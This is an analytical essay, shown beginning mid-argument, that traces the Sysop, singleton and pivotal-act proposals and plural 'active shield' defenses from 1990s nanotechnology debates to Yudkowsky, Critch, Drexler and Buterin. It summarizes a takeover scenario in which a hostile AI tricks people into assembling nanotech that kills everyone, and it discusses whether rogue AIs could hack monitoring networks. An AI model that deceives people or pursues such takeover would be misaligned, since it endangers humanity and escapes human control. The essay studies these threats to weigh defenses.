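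The argument about information is weaker against a Sysop that only blocks a few kinds of harm than against one that tries to satisfy everyone. But a Sysop has to recognize torture inside a program that its owner has disguised, and for that it may need to understand the program at least as well as the owner does. Sandberg, who took part in the debates about both nanarchy and the Sysop, connected the two at the time by adding that an article about nanarchy in the magazine *Extropy* had already covered much of this.

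People in nanotechnology circles knew of the idea. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post that draws on the memories of someone who was there, Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop in his first public talk, to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001. Drexler supplied a line of praise for the front of *Creating Friendly AI*, but it is about the document in general and doesn't endorse a Sysop.

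The AI researcher Ben Goertzel later suggested a more limited guardian, the "AI Nanny". Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes it as having "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". It would protect humanity from dangers such as nanotechnology and delay other AIs until people knew how to make them safe. The nanny is closer to the pivotal act than a Sysop is, because it would hold dangerous technology back for a while rather than govern the Solar System indefinitely.

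### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky wrote most of the online encyclopedia Arbital's entries on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act* is the source of the term's definition, an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "pivotal" at first covered disasters too, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that "upset the current gameboard" by securing a win or making one much more likely.

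Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term because people are tempted to stretch it. Almost anything useful might indirectly help humanity survive AI. A paper on unemployed truck drivers might calm the economy, which might improve relations between countries, which might slow an arms race. The entry excludes such a paper because it would be only one small influence among many. It also excludes curing cancer, which would be wonderful but wouldn't reduce the danger from AI.

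The entry's potential pivotal acts include

- enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are much smarter than anyone alive today;
- using a limited AI to upload researchers and run them at very high speed;
- using such an AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage;
- using it to design or deploy nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the others.

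In one example, an AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal, giving them almost two centuries to work on alignment in a week. They might still fail, but the act counts as pivotal before anyone knows the result because they would no longer be racing everyone else at equal speed. Bostrom had imagined that, after the invention of an assembler, uploads could do two thousand years of thinking in a day, though the entry doesn't refer to him.

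The entry again uses a deck of cards, this time to explain the difference between useful and pivotal. Each ace is now a superintelligence, red if it is good for humanity and black if it is fatal, and cards are dealt until an ace appears or something stops the game. Raising the share of red aces from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but not pivotal, while raising it from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal.

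Yudkowsky had used nearly the same image for the Sysop in 2001, and the proposed remedy had changed more than the problem. A Sysop removes the danger by taking full control, so its builders must give it a complete and correct understanding of what people value. The Arbital entry proposes finding a single task that would be enough to save the situation, because an AI built to do only that task would be much safer to build. The entry doesn't mention Drexler, active shields or the Sysop. The shared metaphor and author are evidence that the pivotal act grew out of the Sysop, but nothing in the entry shows that it grew out of active shields.

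The term spread several years after the entry. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes, from memory, hardly any discussion of it before 2020 and a rapid increase after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021. The post's writer thought most people had picked up the meaning from context. A commenter on the post objected that the term pushes people to think of heroic actions, though people seldom make complex systems safer through heroic changes.

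### Nanomachines that melt chips

Yudkowsky's best-known example appeared in one of those conversations, with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A wiki entry, *Pivotal act*, quotes it as "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which companies train and run advanced AI. Without them, nobody could build a rival to the AI that melted them, at least until more chips were made.

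Yudkowsky (2022) explained the example in *AGI Ruin*, a long essay published on June 5, 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The essay argues that once one developer has an AI able to destroy the world, others will follow. In Yudkowsky's illustration, five more have one within two years. The leader can't end the danger by being careful with its own system, because a careless rival may destroy the world six months later. *AGI Ruin* concludes that while few developers have such AI, they must use it for a pivotal act that stops the rest.

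The essay first presents nanotechnology as the weapon of a hostile AI. The AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then pays or tricks somebody into mixing them. The proteins form a crude factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air. The bacteria ride the jet stream around the world, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky chose this example because engineers had analyzed in some detail what nanotechnology could achieve at a minimum, and he thought that was enough to make his point.

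The link with the older literature is strong here, though the essay doesn't set it out. *Creating Friendly AI* had cited Drexler's *Nanosystems* for a lower bound on how fast molecular computers could run. It had also described almost the same route to nanotechnology, in which an AI solves protein folding and orders what it needs from commercial laboratories, but that AI was humanity's protector. The airborne replicators resemble Freitas's gray dust, whose numbers Yudkowsky had checked in 2000, and the hidden first stage resembles Kurzweil's two-phase attack.

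In the pivotal act, the nanomachines work for the defenders, and their job is easier than that of a shield against replicators because chips are relatively large and don't copy themselves or evolve. But the machines would have to find every GPU in homes, offices and data centers without damaging anything else, and Yudkowsky thought this would make the task needlessly difficult to align. The word "only" in his example has the same purpose as the built-in constraints in Drexler's definition of an active shield. Machines that melted the chips once and then wore out would give the defenders only as much time as it takes to rebuild the industry. If they stayed to melt every new chip, they would in effect be an active shield against computers. No source shows that Yudkowsky had Drexler's definition in mind.

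Yudkowsky offered the example of shutting down all the world's GPUs as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that a pivotal act would need, and said he didn't advocate it. He also used it to test other people's alignment proposals, by asking whether they would work on a system able to do this. He used a stand-in because he believed every known pivotal act was outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people find acceptable in public, and would stay there.

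Yudkowsky offered melting the GPUs as an illustration, but he seriously recommended some act of comparable force. He argued that no weak version existed, because stopping every other AI project would require an AI too powerful for its limits alone to make it safe. He didn't disclose the acts he might actually favor, so readers couldn't judge whether they were gentler than melting the GPUs.

### A pivotal act without a singleton

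The four proposals have a family resemblance, but they differ in who acts and for how long:

| | 1997 recommendations | Sysop | Singleton | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The first group with nanotechnology | A friendly superintelligence | Any single agency at the highest level | Usually a small group with a limited AI |
| Target | Nuclear weapons, then goo | Coercion and violence everywhere | Any threat to its supremacy | Whatever makes a fatal AI likely |
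| Duration | Until everyone has an immune system and a capsule | Indefinite | As long as the order lasts | The act may be short, but its benefit must last |
| Consent | Nobody outside the group | People choose how to live, but not whether to have a Sysop | Possible but not necessary | Possible but not necessary |
| Afterwards | The technology spreads freely | People live as they like within its rules | Depends on its aims | People have better odds, and usually more time |

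A pivotal act need not create a singleton. Fifty uploaded researchers may solve alignment and publish their results without governing anyone. People with greatly enhanced intelligence may live in many countries and disagree with one another. Melting every GPU or building a worldwide shield with one fixed rule wouldn't create a singleton, because governments would still run everything else. A singleton can also form without a pivotal act, for example if nations slowly merge over several centuries. Arbital lists a unified world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as only a borderline case of a pivotal act.

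The forceful acts nevertheless come close to creating a singleton. A team that could destroy every GPU on Earth would probably have a decisive strategic advantage, and the world would remain divided only because the team chose not to take control. If the danger returned whenever someone rebuilt a chip factory, the team would have good reason to stay in charge. An actor can more easily give up power after a milder act with a more lasting benefit. Enhancing human intelligence is relatively mild and its benefit lasts, but it may be too slow if rivals are months away.

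### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, published two months before *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) criticized people who wanted an AI laboratory to shut down all its competitors by force. He had met at least a dozen who were not joking. The methods they had in mind included hacking, threats, mass media campaigns, and tiny robots that would find and destroy hardware.

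He argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. The laboratory has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other institutions will not want to work with them, and as the staff grows, its members will start to distrust one another too. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Competitors who learn of the plan from people who change jobs will fear for their property and even their safety, and will race harder to be first.

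Critch accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that it probably would if the world let careless projects continue. But he denied that the first careful project must therefore destroy the others. He argued that it would probably develop other surprising abilities before it had AGI, and could show them to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation. He thought humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning to build them.

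Commenters replied that Critch had assumed the hard part was already done. One wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts imagine a world in which most organizations aren't worried about AI, and that telling them something is the United Nations' job doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it: "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suggested that any realistic strategy needs both technical and political ability, and needs more of one if it has less of the other.

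Critch replied to *AGI Ruin* later in June with *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough and treats it as a reason not to look for a single act. It argues that many states and companies could instead reach a "pivotal outcome" together through a "pivotal process". Critch's example was an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down equipment running rogue AIs. Different countries and companies could design, build and install the parts piecemeal.

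In the first comment on the post, Yudkowsky asked how the "global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and whether it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He said that he had talked about burning all GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary", and that Critch's version sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Other commenters worried about false alarms, a rogue AI in a country that had not agreed to the network, and whether a monitoring system complex enough to recognize a rogue AI would also be complex enough for the AI to hack.

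Yudkowsky was right that spreading the work among many parties doesn't remove the coercion, since somebody must still deal with those who refuse. But "dictatorship" assumes that one party would be in control, when several governments could each run the emitters on their own territory. His reply also doesn't refute Critch's point about intentions, because rivals react to what they expect a laboratory to do and may race or attack even if it never acts. Gubrud had seen the same danger between states with nanotechnology. The phrase "immune system" goes back to the debates of the 1990s, but Critch credits nobody for it and could have taken it directly from biology.

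### From an act to a treaty

By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop the race. That year he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international treaty to keep anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI, which began by aiming to create a friendly AI, now argues for the same halt.

Yudkowsky defended the treaty in January 2026 in an online debate with Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Sandberg, all veterans of the Extropians' list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who openly sides with Yudkowsky's opponents, describes the debate. Under the treaty, the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that did not comply. Yudkowsky would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if the policy started a conventional war. The others preferred many imperfect safeguards,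 and the discussion returned to a "technological immune system".

This reverses much of what he had argued earlier. *Creating Friendly AI* marked both regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign in its list of policies. In 2001 he told Marlow that stopping AI would mean moving the whole world backward and keeping it there forever. As late as 2022, *AGI Ruin* argued that if all the powerful actors held back, they would only delay the disaster unless hardware and software progress stopped everywhere.

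Mindplex's account suggests why Yudkowsky changed his mind. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers build today's systems without being able to see how they work, and he thinks a superintelligence built this way would kill everyone. If nobody can make an AI trustworthy enough to perform a pivotal act, the first laboratory to build a superintelligence can't use it to save the world. Governments would have to act before it exists, using inspectors and ordinary bombs, though their main target would still be computing hardware.

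The treaty might count as pivotal under Arbital's definition if it held long enough for people to solve alignment or find another way out. It also moves Yudkowsky closer to Critch on who should act, since governments would use the force and would announce their intentions in advance. Signatories would have consented, but countries that refused would face the same threat as the holdouts in Bostrom's 2001 plan. Bostrom expected his restrictions to end once engineers had built a shield, whereas the treaty would have to last until someone learned to build a safe superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take.

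## Could many defenders do the work of one?

Early in the 1997 debate, Anders Sandberg recommended decentralized defense instead of a single authority. In a message that Bostrom quoted on August 20, he wrote that in a nanotech world he would invest in several active shields, each slightly different from everybody else's. In a world with plenty of biotechnology, he would make sure he knew people with good medical knowledge. He called this "not ideal, but perhaps the best we can get".

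The differences matter because an attacker who finds a hole in one shield can use it against every identical copy. Suppose each shield has a 10 percent chance of missing a new replicator, independently of the others. If five shields protect the same ground, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases. If each protects a different country, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will miss it, which gives the replicator somewhere to multiply. Five identical shields would all miss it 10 percent of the time in either arrangement. Diversity therefore helps greatly where shields overlap, but where each covers a different country, it saves most of the countries while making a first foothold more likely. Sandberg wanted several shields for himself, so he seems to have had overlapping ones in mind.

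The subject came up on the list again in February 1998, in a thread called "spears versus shields". Sandberg had remarked that shields weren't keeping pace with spears. The programmer Wei Dai thought anonymity might change this, since nobody can attack a person they can't find, or nanotechnology might provide better defenses. He asked which would be widely available first, personal nuclear weapons or personal defenses against them.

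Michael Lorrey expected cities to buy anti-missile systems for their police once terrorists showed they could use a nuclear weapon in a city. Sandberg answered that terrorists would more likely drive the bomb into town in a van and leave by commuter train. Lorrey then proposed that every community run its own air defense, along with a network of radiation sensors to find bombs on the road and electromagnetic pulses to disable them. Leitl also thought a distributed network would complement hardening individual sites, but he worried more about engineered viruses, because few people can live in sealed habitats.

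Lorrey's network is suited to defending against nuclear bombs, which give off radiation and destroy one city at a time, but a replicator needs no radioactive material and can spread from the first community whose defenses fail. Lorrey also conceded that nobody would build the network until someone had suffered a nuclear attack.

### Shields that watch each other

The fullest plan for plural defense came from inside the Foresight Institute. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), Allison Duettmann, Miller and Peterson proposed "multipolar active shields". Duettmann runs the institute, Peterson co-founded it, and Miller had coined the term "nanarchy". Their chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* cites *Engines of Creation* for the term "active shield" and repeats Drexler's comparison of such shields to white blood cells.

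The authors want to avoid two disasters. In one, cheap technology lets a few people kill everyone. In the other, a central power created to prevent this destroys civilization. They argue that a world government would also consist of individuals, and that the more power it had, the harder ruthless people would compete to run it. If good people won, others would try to overthrow or blackmail them. They cite Robin Hanson's warning that the suicide of such a power could become the suicide of civilization. Even trying to create one is dangerous, since states that feared a takeover might attack first.

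In their plan, many parties each run part of a worldwide, "mutually suspicious" system of sensors and enforcement machines. Each part watches for dangerous activity and also watches the other parts. Drexler had relied on constraints built into the shield, while this plan relies mainly on neighbors who can see a violation and have enough force to stop it.

Inspection is the hardest part to reconcile with freedom, because dangerous work may fit inside a private home. The writer David Brin suggested letting everybody watch everybody else, so that citizens could check their rulers. The authors object that this would destroy privacy, and that powerful organizations could still analyze the information better than anyone else. They prefer an idea from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who pointed out that a bomb-sniffing dog alerts its handler to explosives but reveals nothing else about a bag. Sensors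 would encrypt their data, software would analyze it in encrypted form, and people would see only data that met criteria agreed on beforehand. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything more, might show that the software had followed those criteria.

The paper acknowledges a serious gap. The other parts of the system can detect when one part attacks somebody without cause, but they can't easily detect when it leaks private information. A proof about software also can't show that a sensor reported the truth. Programmers call this the oracle problem, and a dishonest government could use it to hide a workshop from a system that otherwise works perfectly.

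The paper's answer to defection is combined force. Everyone would publish their designs and deploy their shields at the same time, and if one part used force illegitimately, the others would shut it down together. The paper compares this with Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared digital ledger, whose many computers check one another's work. The comparison makes the shield look better than it is, because a computer can repeat another's calculation exactly and ignore a false result with almost no effort, but nobody can repeat or undo a raid on a cellar.

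Combined force also works only if the others act quickly. Suppose ten parties have equal shields and one secretly starts to multiply its machines. It would match the other nine combined after a little more than three doublings, or less than fifty minutes at the fifteen-minute doubling time Gubrud assumed. The parties would therefore have to watch one another's factories almost continuously and have machines already in place to respond.

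The paper describes a related danger during deployment. Simulation may let several countries design a shield well before they can build it, and each may then fear that another will deploy first. The paper offers "no simple answer to this problem." It also expresses doubt that a military power would choose the restrained version. Before the National Security Agency's mass surveillance became public, William Binney, an official there, worked on ThinThread, a prototype that would decrypt a person's data only after a judge had found probable cause. The agency eventually replaced it with a system that lacked this protection.

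As smaller steps, they suggest mutual defense pacts, more trade, and recorders in armed drones, with the footage made public after up to twenty years. These might get governments used to being watched, though none would stop a replicator. They also say they fear that an active shield would itself be "a permanent military takeover". They still propose one because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive regardless, probably with fewer controls.

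### What became of Drexler's leading force

Drexler's writing on security now deals mostly with AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that highly capable AI could be a large collection of services that perform limited tasks, including developing new services, rather than one machine with its own goals. He thought engineers could keep such systems from colluding, but warned that the services might empower bad actors.

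In the 2019 report, Drexler doesn't take a side on central control. He writes that governments might prefer to concentrate strong capabilities in order to control them, or to divide them among interdependent organizations that can see what the others are doing. He considers his model compatible with both.

He has since taken a clearer position in *AI Prospects*, a series of essays he began publishing in 2024, which includes "Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race" (May 2025). By January 2026 he had drawn the series together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He argues there that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning such a race, because nobody knows what rivals have developed in secret, how algorithms will advance, or how a conflict between AI systems would end. In 1986 he expected a leading force to know that it was ahead and to use its lead to build a shield, but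 he now thinks a leading force will probably never know that it is ahead.

He also argues that AI could make everyone so much richer that fighting over shares would hardly be worthwhile. He assumes that each doubling of resources is worth about the same. If total resources grew a thousandfold, a power that kept a half share would gain ten doublings. Seizing enough to hold 90 percent would add less than one more. If a failed attempt left the power with only what it has today, it should try only if it was more than 92 percent sure of success.

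Fear of a later attack would lower that threshold. Drexler accepts that abundance addresses the motive for conquest but not the problem of security. For that, he wants countries to use AI-run industry to deploy "verifiably defensive systems" quickly and together, on a scale that makes attack pointless.

The defenders would check one another through "structured transparency", revealing specific information while protecting other secrets. Its tools include automatic redaction, limits on what inspectors may ask and how often, and rules that require several parties to approve access. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) applies the same approach to oversight within countries and arms control between them. The approach is similar to the encrypted monitoring in *Gaming the Future*.

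*Framework for a Hypercapable World* doesn't use the term "active shield", but it keeps the idea of a defense that rivals can verify is harmless to them. The built-in constraints were supposed to provide this, as were the joint research programs that Drexler recommended in 1991. He now says much more about verification between governments and much less about machines that hunt other machines.

Drexler rejects a race to become the single controller because he considers it a reckless gamble, though he doesn't claim that central control can never work. He still sees a use for coercion, since he thinks a military buildup could pressure adversaries to recognize that cooperation serves their interests. This keeps a little of the idea of a leading force, but he wants the pressure to lead to joint security.

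### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created Ethereum, took a similar position in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier without needing a central authority. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a very decentralized government among powerful neighbors.

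His examples include air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, rapid tests, vaccines that any region can make, more secure software, and tools for checking rumors. He credits the idea to effective altruist writing on differential technology development, the policy Bostrom had recommended in *Existential Risks*. He does not credit Drexler, and his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), mentions neither Drexler nor active shields. The follow-up describes its goal as technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

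Buterin groups the pivotal act with proposals that lead toward a minimal AI world government. His main objection is that people don't trust anyone to run one. He asked on Twitter whether people would rather delay advanced AI by a decade or let a particular group monopolize it with a ten-year lead. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, whichever group he named. The polls were small and reached only his followers, but they illustrate how hard it would be to agree on who should be in charge.

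Buterin also openly acknowledges the weakness of relying on many defenders. Ethereum's developers tried to stop any one program from dominating the network, and it took deliberate, coordinated effort to reduce the leading program's share from above 70 percent to under 45. He fears that with superintelligent AI, the strongest system might pull ahead so quickly that nobody could restore the balance. Bostrom expected a singleton mainly for the same reason.

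Buterin's 2025 follow-up also proposed an emergency brake that would stop industrial AI chips from working unless three international bodies all signed an authorization each week. The signatures would apply to every such chip in the world, so nobody could exempt a favored army. The brake would be used to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Like the satellites Drexler described in 1986, it could not distinguish between sides. It would still be a central control, but it could only shut chips down.

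*My response to AI 2027* (2025) gives Buterin's clearest statement of how local defense should work. It responds to a widely read scenario in which an AI secretly infects nearly everyone with engineered diseases and then kills them. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warning of infection by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. He adds that a high chance of partial failure may deter an attacker who already has a lot to lose.

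Such local defense can work only if some providers of physical security are independent of the attacker, the attacker cannot hack every defense at once, and the attacker does not control information so completely that nobody tries to resist.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, preferred armor where it was feasible, but wrote that societies prevent murder mostly by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armor. He also thought defenders whose AI was six months behind would probably lose. Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of AI takeover, replied that a six-month lag seemed tolerable, since an attacker would need years to build much of its physical equipment.

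In another comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of AI companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. Those systems might then share the same flaws and lack the diversity that Sandberg had recommended. Yudkowsky, also commenting on the post, asked why, if defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead, nobody had already built one that could talk people out of AI-induced delusions. Lorrey had made a similar point in 1998, conceding that no city would install sensors before the first bomb.

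Buterin believes that defenders will eventually win in computer security, because developers will use AI to find every serious bug before they release their software. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who heads the security company Irregular, objects to focusing on the long run. He thinks AI is currently increasing the power to attack faster than the power to defend. Bostrom had made the same point about nanotechnology when he warned of a period of vulnerability before the shield was ready. Buterin hasn't changed his aim. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a May 2026 conversation, Buterin, Dew and Pande discuss "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

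### One secret workshop

Suppose a dozen people secretly build a replicator in a rented workshop. It can live in the open, copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and multiplies faster than the nearest defenses can destroy it. Others can stop it only by finding the workshop before the release or by sending help very soon afterwards.

Having more defenders doesn't by itself gain much time. If 100 communities have equal stocks of defending machines and send them all, they can handle 100 times as many replicators as one community could. But the replicators multiply a hundredfold in an hour and 51 minutes, or less than seven doublings. At the 100 seconds per copy that Freitas thought possible, they take only 11 minutes. Even the slower replicators multiply twelvefold in each hour that governments spend getting one another's permission. A single owner would avoid that delay, but so would neighbors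 who had agreed in advance to let each other's machines cross the border automatically.

Finding the workshop first would be far better, and several watchers can do that more reliably than one. Suppose five independent watchers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing it. If one alarm is enough to send inspectors, they will find the workshop 97 percent of the time, but if three watchers must agree, they will find it only half the time. Acting on single alarms also produces more mistakes. If each watcher wrongly suspects 1 percent of innocent workshops, inspectors would search about 5 percent of them, compared with one in 100,000 if three watchers had to agree. A reasonable rule would let any watcher order a search but require several to authorize force.

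The plural proposals make different demands, and a defender of the singleton would have a different reply to each:

| Proposal | Detection | Speed | Cost of defense | Reply from a defender of the singleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's diverse shields | At least one shield in each place recognizes a replicator it has never met | The shields are already on the spot | Every place can afford several shields | Poor or careless places will have one shield or none |
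| Multipolar active shields | Rivals can inspect every workshop without trusting its government's sensors | Other parties respond within minutes | Sensors and enforcement machines can cover the world several times over | The parties may fight one another before they find the workshop |
| Drexler's verified defenses | Transparency exposes small groups as well as armies | Countries deploy defenses before anyone can build the replicator | AI-run industry makes defense much cheaper than attack | Fanatics don't care about shared wealth |
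| Buterin's defensive acceleration | Local sensors notice the replicator early and warn everyone | Local defenses slow it until help arrives | Ordinary towns can pay for protection | Armor alone can't stop something that never needs to enter a building |

The case is hardest for Buterin, because his eighteenfold reduction works against a virus, which dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. A replicator that feeds on plants can multiply without infecting anybody. Buterin admits that his biological defenses don't cover "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which may be the nearest biological equivalent. To stop replicators, he would need active shields, machines that destroy them in the open environment.

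Energy use is probably the smallest obstacle for the other defenders. By Freitas's figures, even five overlapping networks that inspected every living cell about once a year would use only half a percent of the power humanity generated in 2000. But the networks would have to tell one another's machines from the enemy's, which becomes harder as each owner makes its machines more distinctive.

A defender of the singleton would object that all of this fails wherever inspectors may not go. The group will rent its workshop in a country that refuses them, so the other countries must force their way in or accept the risk. The defender would add that using force makes those countries the single power they hoped to avoid, but by Bostrom's own definition, an alliance that enforces one rule and leaves taxes and borders to its members isn't a singleton. The alliance would still have to stay united and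 win every such confrontation, which is much more than any arms-control agreement has managed.

A single controller must also meet demanding conditions: it must be able to look everywhere, act at once, and stay trustworthy for as long as the danger lasts. The last condition is the least likely to hold, because the dozen people might work for the controller. If any controller has a 5 percent chance of falling into such hands in a century, the chance that at least one of ten independent controllers will do so is 40 percent. Ten are then safer than one only if the others can contain a rogue about seven times in eight. They might manage that if they had already inspected its factories and had machines in place to respond within minutes, but they would almost certainly fail if they learned of the replicator only when it crossed the border.
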